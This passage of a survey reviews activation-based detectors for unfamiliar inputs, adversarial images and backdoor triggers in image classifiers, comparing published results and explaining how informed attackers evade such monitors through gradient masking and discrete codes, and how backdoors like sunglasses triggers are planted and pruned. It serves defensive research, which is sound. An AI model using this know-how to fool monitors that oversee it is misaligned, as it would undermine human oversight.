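Olber and colleagues use abnormal images to choose all of NAP's settings, including the layers, the percentile p, the type of pooling and the distance threshold. The right choice depends heavily on which abnormal images they use. They give an example from the fifth layer of a VGG-16 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. With p = 30, accuracy was 83% for separating clothes from handwritten digits and 67% for separating clothes from random noise. With p = 90, it was 64% for digits and 79% for noise. A developer who tuned the detector on noise would choose 90 and report 79%, but would get only 64% if the unfamiliar images were digits.

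*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) presents a test that exposes this problem. It uses three datasets: normal images, outliers for tuning the detector, and different outliers for the final score. The tuned detector has to separate the normal images from the third set without further adjustment. In the example above, the developer would tune on noise and report the 64%. The test leaves out deliberately altered images, which exploit weaknesses of particular types of network.

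They used seven image collections and two kinds of random noise. Six of the collections can serve as the source, and each experiment combines a source with one of the other datasets as tuning outliers and another as test outliers. This would give 336 experiments, but the actual number is 308. That fits if two of the sources never serve as outliers for each other, presumably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, whose classes largely overlap. The usual two-dataset test allows only 46 pairs.

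The difference was so large that Shafaei and colleagues called two-dataset results misleading for practical use. They ran more than 10,000 experiments with existing detectors, and accuracy fell towards that of random guessing as the images became larger and more realistic. The protocol still assumes that a developer has some outliers to tune on. An average over 308 experiments is also a weak guide to any particular deployment, since it gives pictures of digits about as much weight as photographs.

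### How NAP compared with detectors that read values

Olber and colleagues ran all 308 experiments on two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, NAP had an average AUROC of 0.914, and the runner-up, Mahalanobis distance, had 0.884. On ResNet-50, NAP had 0.857 and ODIN had 0.856. ODIN is a continuous-score method that rescales the network's output probabilities after slightly altering the image. The averages conceal large differences between the training sets:

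| Training images | NAP, VGG-16 | Mahalanobis, VGG-16 | ODIN, VGG-16 | NAP, ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 | ODIN, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.925 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.888 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.784 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.760 |
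| STL-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.805 | 0.758 | 0.889 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photos, 200 classes) | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.832 |

NAP did best on VGG-16 with STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, where it beat every other detector in the study. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than Mahalanobis distance and ODIN on both networks. On ResNet-50, it tied with ODIN almost entirely because of its results on digits and clothes. These two datasets are a weak test, because a simple detector that uses no classifier and only compares a new image's raw pixels with those of the nearest training image scored 0.998 and 0.986 on them.

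The tie is also fragile because Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations on each network and selected those that did best in these same 308 experiments. This partly undoes the protection the third dataset is meant to give. On ResNet-50, the other configuration they selected scored 0.853, slightly below ODIN. On VGG-16, the accuracy of the 16 configurations ranged from 79.6% to 83.3%, and Mahalanobis distance, at 82.3%, would have beaten most of them. The lead of 0.03 in AUROC on VGG-16 is more convincing, but its exact size is uncertain.

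On a GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 graphics card, NAP took 8 milliseconds per image with VGG-16 and 15 with ResNet-50, including the time to run the network, compared with 217 and 86 for Mahalanobis distance. The energy score, which uses the final layer's values instead of bits, was faster still, at 3 and 8 milliseconds, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.815 and 0.825.

None of this isolates the effect of turning values into bits, because NAP differs from the Mahalanobis detector in several other ways. It searches for the nearest training image instead of the nearest class average, selects its layers using outliers, and pools by taking the maximum. A nearest-neighbour search over the pooled values of the same layers would have shown how much the bits helped or hurt detection, but the comparison does not include one.

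### The case for keeping the distribution

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, argue that reducing a unit to "on" or "off" discards valuable detail about how its activations are distributed. They criticise two other binary methods on these grounds but do not test NAP. Their own detector, NAC, records how often each unit's activation fell within each range of values on normal data.

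The first step is to compute a state for each unit, which combines its activation z with its influence on the network's confidence. Confidence here is D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's output probabilities. It is zero if the network considers all classes equally likely and grows as the output becomes more one-sided. The state is

ẑ = σ(α · z · ∂D/∂z),

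where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply it does so. A unit whose activation is large but has no effect on confidence gets a state of 0.5, the same as a unit that is off.

The second step divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, typically 50, and counts how many training images put the unit's state in each. An interval with at least O\* images has a coverage of 1, and one with fewer has a coverage equal to its count divided by O\*. Suppose O\* is 50 and a new image puts the states of three units in intervals that contain 400, 30 and 0 training images. Their coverage is 1, 0.6 and 0, which averages 0.53. NAC adds up these averages over several layers and flags the image if the sum is low. NAC needs little data, and 1,000 training images were enough for the convolutional networks in the study.

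On OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks for this problem, NAC had the best average of the 22 detectors tested. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.946 and its FPR95 was 18.3%, compared with 0.930 and 24.3% for a nearest-neighbour detector. With CIFAR-100, the results were 0.870 and 40.1%, compared with 0.817 and 50.7% for ViM, which combines features with logits. NAC did not do best on every dataset. For example, with the CIFAR-100 network, it accepted 73.6% of the scene photographs from Places365 as familiar, compared with 53.6% for relative Mahalanobis distance.

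The ImageNet results call for some caution, for the reason Shafaei and colleagues gave. Following the benchmark's rules, Liu and colleagues tuned NAC on 1,763 images from the OpenImage-O collection, then used the rest of the collection as one of three test sets. On ResNet-50, NAC's average AUROC over the three was 0.953, slightly below the 0.957 of ASH, a method that prunes activations. NAC led overall because it also worked on a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. On that network, NAC scored 0.932 and ASH scored 0.516.

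One ablation gives some evidence on whether the lost detail matters. In a single layer of the CIFAR-10 network, AUROC was 0.932 with 50 intervals. It fell to 0.918 with a coarser record of 10 intervals, and to 0.897 with 1,000, which fit the particular training images too closely. Liu and colleagues did not report a result for two intervals, which would have been the closest equivalent of on and off.

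A larger part of NAC's advantage comes from weighting units by their influence. In the last block of ResNet-50, coverage of the plain activations gave an AUROC of 0.894 and an FPR95 of 45.7%, and weighting improved these to 0.946 and 26.9%. The unweighted values were not enough to beat the better existing detectors.

Another reason NAC needs fine detail and NAP does not is that NAC assesses each unit separately. If a unit is on for 400 training images and off for 600, both states are familiar, so neither indicates that a new image is unfamiliar. NAP compares whole patterns, so it can detect that two units are on together when they only fired separately in training. The objection is therefore strong against detectors that judge each unit by its own on/off state, but weaker against those that compare combinations.

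### On/off shares and values from the same layers

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, almost as a by-product. Its detector builds on the clustered box monitors described earlier. It scores a new image by how many of the image's measurements fall outside the best-fitting box of the class the network chose, rather than only accepting or rejecting the image.

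For each channel, they take three measurements: the largest value, the smallest value (before ReLU removes the negative ones), and the share of positions at which the value is positive. If a channel has 16 positions and 5 are positive, the share is 0.31. The share uses only on/off states, though by counting them it keeps more than one bit per channel. In one experiment, the researchers built the boxes from one type of measurement at a time, on the same ResNet-18 networks and with the same clusters. They also tried the values in the penultimate layer, just before the logits. The table gives the AUROC:

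| Measurement in the boxes | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions that are on | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.872 | 0.721 |
| Largest value | 0.933 | 0.897 | 0.875 | 0.758 |
| Smallest value | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| All four together | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |

"Far" outliers, such as digits, house numbers and textures, are very different from the training images. "Near" outliers are photographs of other everyday things. For the network with ten classes, the on/off share detected far outliers best, even better than all four measurements combined. For the network with 100 classes, it was clearly the worst at detecting near outliers, scoring 0.075 below the penultimate layer. Both gaps were much larger than the variation between training runs.

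A plausible explanation is that a picture of a very different kind changes which filters respond and over how much of the image, while a picture of an unknown animal triggers mostly the same filters as a known one and differs mainly in how strongly they respond. Misuse of a language model may be closer to the second case, because a harmful request can look very much like a harmless one.

### Comparing sparse codes over several layers

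Two papers from 2026 replace the classifier's own units with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) present a method called SAID, which trains a separate top-k autoencoder on each of four layers of a trained classifier, using only the classifier's normal training images. For every class and layer, SAID then stores the average sparse code of the training images. That makes 4,000 averages for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search a large collection of individual images.

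A new image first gets a class from the classifier. In each layer, SAID then computes the cosine similarity between the image's code z and the stored average μ for that class,

s = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖),

and takes the mean over the four layers. A low mean marks the image as unfamiliar.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on eight collections of images whose content is not in ImageNet, including plants, textures, digits and COVID-19 scans. On a vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 and an average FPR95 of 26.4%. Mahalanobis distance, which had the best AUROC of the seven other methods, averaged 0.894 and 35.2%. On ResNet-50, SAID and ViM had nearly equal AUROCs (0.896 and 0.893), but SAID's FPR95 was slightly worse (30.5% against 29.3%). They also report that SAID had the best average AUROC on both networks for images with familiar content but altered appearance, such as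 blurred photographs and drawings.

SAID's lead on the vision transformer comes largely from the easier collections. On digits, SAID accepted 3.5% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 13.6% for Mahalanobis distance. On SSB-Hard, which contains classes chosen to resemble those of ImageNet, SAID accepted 83.8% and Mahalanobis distance 84.0%.

Part of the gain also comes from using earlier layers as well as the last, which raised SAID's AUROC on every collection. Textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while NINCO, another hard collection of unknown classes, stood out most in the last. A nearest-neighbour detector gained even more from the earlier layers, whether it used sparse codes or ordinary activations, but its scores remained below SAID's. The sparse codes may therefore add something beyond the extra layers.

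SAID is only partly a firing-set method, because cosine similarity depends on the relative strengths of the features as well as on which ones fire. Suppose a class has an average code of (4, 1) on two features and zero on all others. Images with the codes (4, 1) and (8, 2) both have a similarity of 1, because cosine similarity does not depend on overall strength. An image with the code (1, 4) has a similarity of only 0.47. All three images have the same firing set, so a detector that kept only the set could not distinguish them.

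The codes are not very sparse either. The autoencoders for the vision transformer have 2,048 features, of which 128 are active in the two earlier layers and 384, almost a fifth, in the two later ones. Performance improved as the researchers increased the number of active features, levelling off only at about 448. Widening the autoencoder beyond 1,024 features made little difference. If sparsity itself made unfamiliar images stand out, fewer active features should have worked better.

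Karmacharya and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked better than the other distance measures they tried. They suggest that the relative pattern of active features may matter more than overall magnitude. The result is consistent with this, but a relative pattern also includes how strong the features are compared with each other, which a list of active features leaves out.

Unlike NAP's bits, the sparse features give a readable account of what the classifier responded to. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label each feature from the 25 training images that activated it most, then judge whether the labels of an image's strongest features suited that image. The labels suited familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, and the gap was wider in later layers. An operator could use such labels to see why an image had a low score, though they do not affect the score.

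### The right features, more weakly

Oh, Shin and Kim (*Sparsity as a Key*, 2026) looked more closely at which features unfamiliar images activate. They trained one top-k autoencoder on the 768-number final summary vector of a vision transformer. For each image, 128 of the autoencoder's 7,680 features (1.7%) are active, so the code is much sparser than SAID's.

For each ImageNet class, they took the 5% of features with the highest average activation as its core features. These sets hardly overlapped between classes, except for closely related classes such as different breeds of cat. This is promising for a firing-set detector, because a familiar image should then produce a recognisable set.

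Unfamiliar images, however, produced much the same firing sets. Photographs of wild plants that the classifier mistook for a plant pot activated the core features of "plant pot" and barely activated those of an unrelated class, "rosehip". The same happened in the other collections. The classifier chooses a class because the image activates that class's features, so an unfamiliar image's firing set will usually resemble that of the chosen class. The driving monitor's test showed an extreme case of this problem, in which many misread digits had exactly the pattern of the wrong digit.

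What did differ was strength. Unfamiliar images activated the core features more weakly, and their profile was flatter. In familiar images, a few features dominated and the rest fell away quickly. Oh and colleagues built their score on this difference in shape. They take the 15% of features that are strongest on average in the predicted class, 1,152 in all, and divide each activation by the total so that they add up to 1. With P for the new image's profile and Q for the class average, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

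Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ).

For example, suppose a class has three such features with an average profile of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An image with activations of 6, 3 and 1 has this profile and scores 0. An image with activations of 2, 2 and 2 has the same firing set, but its profile is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and it scores about 0.24. An image with activations of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 also scores 0, because dividing by the total removes overall strength. The score therefore measures only the flattening, not the general weakness that the researchers also observed.

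They compared this score with two simpler ones on the same codes. Its average AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.853 for Euclidean distance and 0.814 for cosine similarity. In SAID, cosine similarity performed best. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two methods use different layers, have different numbers of active features and compare different amounts of the code. The best way to compare sparse codes seems to depend on the details of the autoencoder.

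Both papers use five of the same test collections and the same type of vision transformer. They also report nearly the same figures for ordinary Mahalanobis distance on these collections, so a rough comparison is reasonable. The averages below are calculated from the individual results.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | Sparse codes, four layers | 0.889 | 38.8% |
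| Mahalanobis, normalised | Activation values | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | Activation values | 0.885 | 40.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Activation values | 0.876 | 43.4% |
| Oh and colleagues' score | Sparse codes, one layer | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Activation values | 0.872 | 44.4% |

Oh and colleagues emphasise that their method has the lowest FPR95 in their main comparison, which includes the two Mahalanobis detectors only without normalisation. They separately tested normalised versions, which simply adjust the activation vectors before measuring distance. These versions beat their method on both averages and come close to SAID without using an autoencoder. Their method also did worse than ViM when they used CIFAR-100 as the normal data, with an FPR95 of 45.4% against 40.2%.

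SAID's remaining lead over normalised Mahalanobis distance is 0.002 in AUROC, and researchers would need to run both in the same study to tell whether it is real. Both sparse methods in the table depend on how strongly features fire relative to one another. Oh and colleagues' observations suggest that a detector using only the set of features that fire would do worse on these images, since that set tends to match the one for familiar images.

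## Detecting adversarial images from activation codes and paths

Unlike an unfamiliar photograph, which usually reaches a classifier by accident, an adversarial image is made to fool it, and its maker may also know about the detector. Some researchers have argued that firing patterns have a special advantage against such attackers, who can change a continuous value gradually but can only flip a bit.

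### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial images switch on different combinations of late-layer ReLU units than natural images do. Their detector cuts each unit's output into two levels, which gives an ordinary firing pattern, or into four. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares new cases with selected training cases, then judges the resulting code. It computes

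f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b,

where c is the new code and the cᵢ are stored codes. Each yᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the stored code came from a natural or an adversarial image. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b, and σ controls how far the influence of a stored code reaches.

With two levels, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is the Hamming distance. If σ is 2, a stored code's vote is multiplied by 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 8, and 0.007 at distance 40. The SVM's output is therefore a weighted vote of the stored codes, in which only close ones matter. Unlike the driving monitor, the SVM needs adversarial images for training.

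Lu and colleagues argue that this design is hard to evade. Many attacks rely on the gradient, which describes how a score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Cutting activations into levels makes the detector's score change in steps, so most tiny changes to the image have no effect on it and the gradient is zero. A small σ also hinders these attacks, because the score barely changes until the code is close to a stored one. An attacker would have to search among discrete codes for one that the SVM accepts.

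They also sketch a proof that this search is intractable. The images that give a unit a prescribed bit can form disconnected regions, so the search problem is not convex. But attackers routinely fool ordinary classifiers, which is also a non-convex problem.

### How well SafetyNet detected attacks

The researchers tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the training and test images came from the same attack, it did about as well as an earlier detector, a small neural network that reads the continuous activations. When they trained both detectors on one attack and tested them on others, SafetyNet's performance fell less than the earlier detector's. They suggest that coarse codes hide subtle features peculiar to one attack. But the two detectors use different classifiers, so the codes may not fully explain the difference.

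A second test used a system that judges whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. With SafetyNet, 9.7% of fake inputs passed as real without any attack, 9.9% passed when attacks targeted only the classifier, and 16.3% passed when attacks also targeted the detector. With the detector that reads activation values, the rates were 8.4%, 13.4% and 26.3%. Without any attack, the two detectors wrongly rejected similar shares of genuine inputs, 9.4% for SafetyNet and 10.2% for the other.

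Results were mixed for types of fake inputs that were absent from training. Only 4.2% of inputs with a blank depth map were classified as real, compared with about 28% of frames from an animated film and about 40% of images from another depth dataset. The last two figures come from only 54 and 30 images, respectively.

Lu and colleagues report how often an informed attacker got a CIFAR-10 image past both the classifier and the detector, which used the four-level codes. The last two columns below are calculated from their detailed results and cover only the images that the classifier got wrong.

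| Attack | Attempts that beat both, SafetyNet | Attempts that beat both, detector on values | Misclassified images missed, SafetyNet | Misclassified images missed, detector on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 19.7% | 20.7% | 50% | 34% |
| Small total change | 18.7% | 12.3% | 63% | 31% |
| Every pixel changed slightly | 6.9% | 1.9% | 28% | 7% |
| DeepFool (smallest change that alters the label) | 22.0% | 96.2% | 23% | 100% |

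SafetyNet did far better against DeepFool, but it missed a larger share of the misclassified images in the other three rows. Its figures in the first column are low partly because most of those attempts failed to fool even the classifier, which suggests that the attacks were weak. On ImageNet, fewer attempts beat SafetyNet than beat the other detector for all five attacks.

A further check rejects any CIFAR-10 image whose second most likely class has more than a quarter of the probability of the first. This lowered the figures in SafetyNet's first column to between 3% and 10%, but it also rejected 7.2% of normal images. The check uses the classifier's output probabilities, so this added protection does not come from the activation code.

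### Missing gradients and missing adversarial images

A zero gradient deprives some attacks of guidance. It does not show that there are no nearby images that would get past the system.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple example. He takes a classifier g with no defences and rounds its inputs first, using the staircase function

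h(x) = ceil(cx) / c,

where "ceil" means rounding up and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. The combined system g(h(x)) has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from gradients, would therefore rate it as highly robust.

With c = 255, h leaves ordinary image files unchanged, because they already store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Every adversarial image file that fools g therefore also fools the "protected" system. SafetyNet's codes are also step functions, though much coarser ones, so a zero gradient is no better as evidence there.

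Researchers call this effect gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises defences that rely on it because they exploit weaknesses in particular attacks and leave the adversarial examples in place. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that networks with binarised values mask gradients more strongly than full-precision networks but only appear more robust.

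Lu and colleagues' test of SafetyNet against informed attackers relied on an approximation of the detector, which they acknowledge could differ considerably from the real one. An attack might therefore fail because the approximation was poor. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) got adversarial MNIST digits past SafetyNet.

A more general reason for doubt comes from Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He assumes a detector that works for all changes up to some size ε. It accepts the original image and classifies it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. From this detector he builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

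1. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

If an attacker changes an image by at most ε/2, the original is within the search radius, so the search always finds an image that the detector accepts. That image is at most ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. The new classifier therefore resists all changes up to ε/2.

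Robust classifiers are hard to build, so a detector's claimed accuracy is doubtful if it implies a classifier far better than any known. On CIFAR-10, a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 per colour value would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255. The best known classifier at the time reached about 79% against changes of 4/255. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

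Lu and colleagues argue that evasive images are hard to find. The theorem does not quite refute this, because it concerns whether such images exist, and its search step could take impossibly long. A detector could in principle be safe because the search is too hard. But the staircase example shows that discreteness alone does not make the search hard, and some evasive inputs require no search. In the driving monitor's test, for example, some misread digits exactly matched a stored pattern.

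### Recording only what carried the decision

A full firing pattern gives the same weight to units that determined the output and units that didn't affect it. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) keep only the units that determined the output. They call the result the effective path, by analogy with the route a program takes through its code.

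The method works backwards from the output of the predicted class. Each unit in the previous layer contributes its activation times the weight of its connection. The method ranks these contributions and keeps the fewest whose sum reaches a fraction θ of the output, normally half. If the output is 2.0 and the contributions are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two are enough. The method then repeats this step for each unit it has kept, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

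Extracting a path requires activation values, but the path itself is a set of bits, one for each unit and connection, that mark whether it is included. The path of a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images. In a small digit classifier, the paths of two classes have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. The overlap between 5 and 8 is higher, at 0.6, while the digit 1 has an average overlap of only 0.35 with the other digits.

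A class path is so much larger than the path of one image that the ordinary Jaccard overlap between them would be close to zero. Qiu and colleagues therefore compare the image's path with the part of it that lies inside the class path, which gives

J = |S ∩ S_p| / |S|,

where S is the set of connections in the image's path and S_p is the set for the predicted class p. An image with 200 connections, 190 of them in the class path, scores 0.95. In the digit classifier, nearly all normal test images scored 1, and most adversarial ones scored less.

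For larger networks, the method computes the overlap separately for each layer, and also computes these overlaps for the class that the network ranks second. An adversarial image often has an unusually high overlap with its second-ranked class, because that class tends to be the correct one. The final score is a weighted sum of all these overlaps, with weights trained on a sample of adversarial images.

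For attacks that aim for any wrong class, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on digits. On ImageNet, it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for the eight-layer AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50. The detector generalised well to attacks absent from its training. It generally did better than an earlier path method that stores a continuous importance value for every channel. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the detector's paths being binary, which makes it easy to combine many images into one path. Another reason may be that the older method gives its final classifier 15,104 numbers per image for ResNet-50, which makes overfitting more likely.

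Extracting a full path was slow, taking 1.4 seconds for AlexNet and 68 seconds for ResNet-50. Using only the last few layers cut this to under a second for both. For AlexNet, using the last three layers was nearly as accurate as using the full path against most attacks.

### Ptolemy

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) is designed to make path detection fast enough to run with every prediction. It stores each path as a string of bits, one per unit, and combines the paths of a class's training images by bitwise OR. For example, the paths 11000 and 01010 give the class path 11010. After about 100 images, the class path hardly grows any more. To check a new image, Ptolemy compares the image's path with that of the predicted class by bitwise AND, then passes the similarity to a small classifier made of decision trees.

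A combined path takes little memory to store and little compute to check, but it does not record which units were active together. For example, if two images have the paths 1100 and 0011, their combined path is 1111. This fully contains the path 1010, even though neither image produced that path. The box monitors for driving had the same weakness.

Gan and colleagues designed additions to an AI chip that would enlarge it by 5.2%, and simulated four versions of the method. In the table, "cumulative" refers to the ranking and adding described above, which a fixed threshold replaces with a single comparison. Forward versions select units while the network is running, so they can work in parallel with it. The last two columns give total running time as a multiple of the time without detection.

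| Version | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, cumulative | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Mixed | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The paper's headline overhead of 2% applies to the fastest version on AlexNet. On the deeper network, the same version doubles the running time. The fastest version's AUROC on AlexNet was 0.03 below the effective path's, while the backward versions exceeded the effective path by up to 0.02. The fastest version is close to an ordinary firing pattern with a raised threshold, so tracing the decision backwards seems to improve accuracy only modestly.

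Gan and colleagues also tested Ptolemy against attackers with full knowledge of it. Detection became worse as the attacks took more layers into account, but Ptolemy still caught many of the images. This is encouraging but not conclusive. As with SafetyNet, the attacks may have failed because they were poorly suited to the detector. Gan and colleagues could not optimise directly for the discrete path, so their attacks pursued a stricter goal than evading the detector requires. They left better searches to future work.

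### When the network is confidently wrong

*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the effective path on a wider range of inputs. It also presents a new detector that uses a different kind of path. Each of these critical paths contains one unit per layer, and the detector reads the activation values along it. For each class, a search tries 5,000 random changes to a path and keeps those that help separate normal images from a sample of anomalies. The detector combines 21 such paths by a vote.

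They also compared bits with values. They ran the effective-path detector in its original form, which measures overlap, and separately read the activation values along 21 chains of units taken from the effective paths. The table shows the AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first five rows are adversarial attacks.

| Abnormal images | Effective path, overlap | Effective path, values | Critical paths, values |
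|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.729 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.791 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| JSMA | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.867 | 0.856 | 0.976 |
| DeepFool | 0.876 | 0.854 | 0.975 |
| House numbers (out-of-distribution) | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Fooling images | 0.417 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across the five networks in the study, the version using activation values outperformed the version using overlap in 14 of 25 adversarial cases and did worse in 11. Activation values were clearly better for FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly, while overlap was usually better for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which search for very small changes. On out-of-distribution images, activation values were better in all 18 comparisons. The two versions also use different final classifiers, so the loss of magnitudes does not explain the whole gap.

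Overlap performed worst on fooling images, shown in the last row. These are meaningless pictures evolved until a network assigns them to a class with high confidence. On all five networks, overlap had an AUROC of between 0.42 and 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that the effective path starts from the predicted class, so if the network is as confident as it would be for a normal image, the path looks normal too. Oh and colleagues observed something similar in the sparse features of unfamiliar images.

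SafetyNet, by contrast, detected high-confidence adversarial images more easily. This may be because its code covers every unit in a layer, including units that play no part in the decision, while an effective path leaves those out. Qiu and colleagues had also reported an AUROC of 0.91 for unrecognisable images on AlexNet. The two studies used different networks, so the failure may not be universal.

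The critical-path detector's performance depends heavily on which anomalies guide its search. When the search used only FGSM images, the detector's AUROC on Carlini–Wagner images fell from 0.976 to 0.849 for the network in the table. The attacks in these experiments did not target the detector.

### Detectors in 2026

Newer path detectors keep more information. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) selects the units whose activations exceed a threshold, as a firing pattern does, but also records the magnitudes of those activations and the weights that connect the units. A graph neural network then classifies the result. Its AUROC was above 0.99 for all six attacks on CIFAR-10 images, and it stayed above 0.99 when the training and test attacks were of different types.

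These results come from an easy setting, in which the attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the 8/255 common in such tests. Extracting the graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image, even though the classifier was small. Ben Hmida and Khan did not test attackers who target the detector, and they have not yet separated the contribution of the active units from that of the magnitudes and weights.

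*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) presents a detector designed to resist informed attackers. Its "activation signatures" record activation values rather than on/off patterns. The signature for each class consists of up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine images from adversarial ones, with their typical values and spread. The signatures are used only to create difficult training images for a second network, the verifier. Once deployed, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class that the first network chose.

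The researchers attacked each detector with full knowledge of its score and limited the change to 8/255 per colour value. Across three image collections, the verifier's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81. With false alarms on about 5% of normal images, it still accepted 51% to 57% of the successful adversarial images. The detectors that read activation values directly did much worse. On CIFAR-10, a simplified Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.006 and accepted every adversarial image, and a linear classifier on the activations accepted 98%. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the detector generally rated adversarial images as more normal than the normal ones. Reading full activation values therefore doesn't protect a detector by itself, though the comparison included no detector based on firing patterns.

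The verifier's robustness came from training on images designed to fool it, not from the signatures. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that training, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a version trained without the signatures had a higher AUROC, 0.83 against 0.79, and accepted fewer adversarial images. The signatures mainly helped the verifier classify normal images more accurately. The protection was also narrow, because the verifier accepted about 95% of successful adversarial images on two of the three datasets when attacks limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each colour value.

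## Finding backdoor triggers from the units they switch on

An attacker creates a backdoor by training a network to respond to a trigger, whereas an adversarial image exploits weaknesses in a network that its developers trained in good faith. The backdoored network may use particular units to respond to the trigger. If those units stay off for ordinary inputs, their firing should reveal the trigger.

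### Silent units in image and speech classifiers

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studies this possibility from the perspective of a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The customer has clean test data but does not know whether the network has a backdoor, or what the trigger would be. The paper reproduces three backdoors from earlier work. A particular pair of sunglasses makes a face-recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern makes a network that recognises spoken digits report the next digit up. A sticky note on a traffic sign makes a traffic-sign detector mistake the sign for another type.

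They call a unit dormant if its output is zero and active otherwise. In the face and speech networks, they found units that were dormant on clean inputs but were active when the trigger was present. Earlier researchers had found the same for traffic signs.

Their defence deletes such units. The customer runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer, and removes units one by one, starting with the lowest average. (A "unit" here is a whole channel.) This typically goes through three phases:

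1. The customer removes units that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and nothing changes.
2. The customer removes units that only triggered inputs activate. The backdoor stops working, while accuracy on clean inputs stays about the same.
3. The customer starts removing units that clean inputs need. Accuracy falls, and the customer stops.

The customer cannot tell when the second phase begins. If two units both have an average activation of zero on clean inputs and only one fires for the sunglasses, the customer cannot tell them apart without the sunglasses and has to remove both. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the units in the layer were removed, so most of the layer did little for clean inputs.

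Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data, both on its own and after pruning. The table shows how often each trigger still worked. For pruning alone, the customer stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%.

| Backdoor | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
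| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

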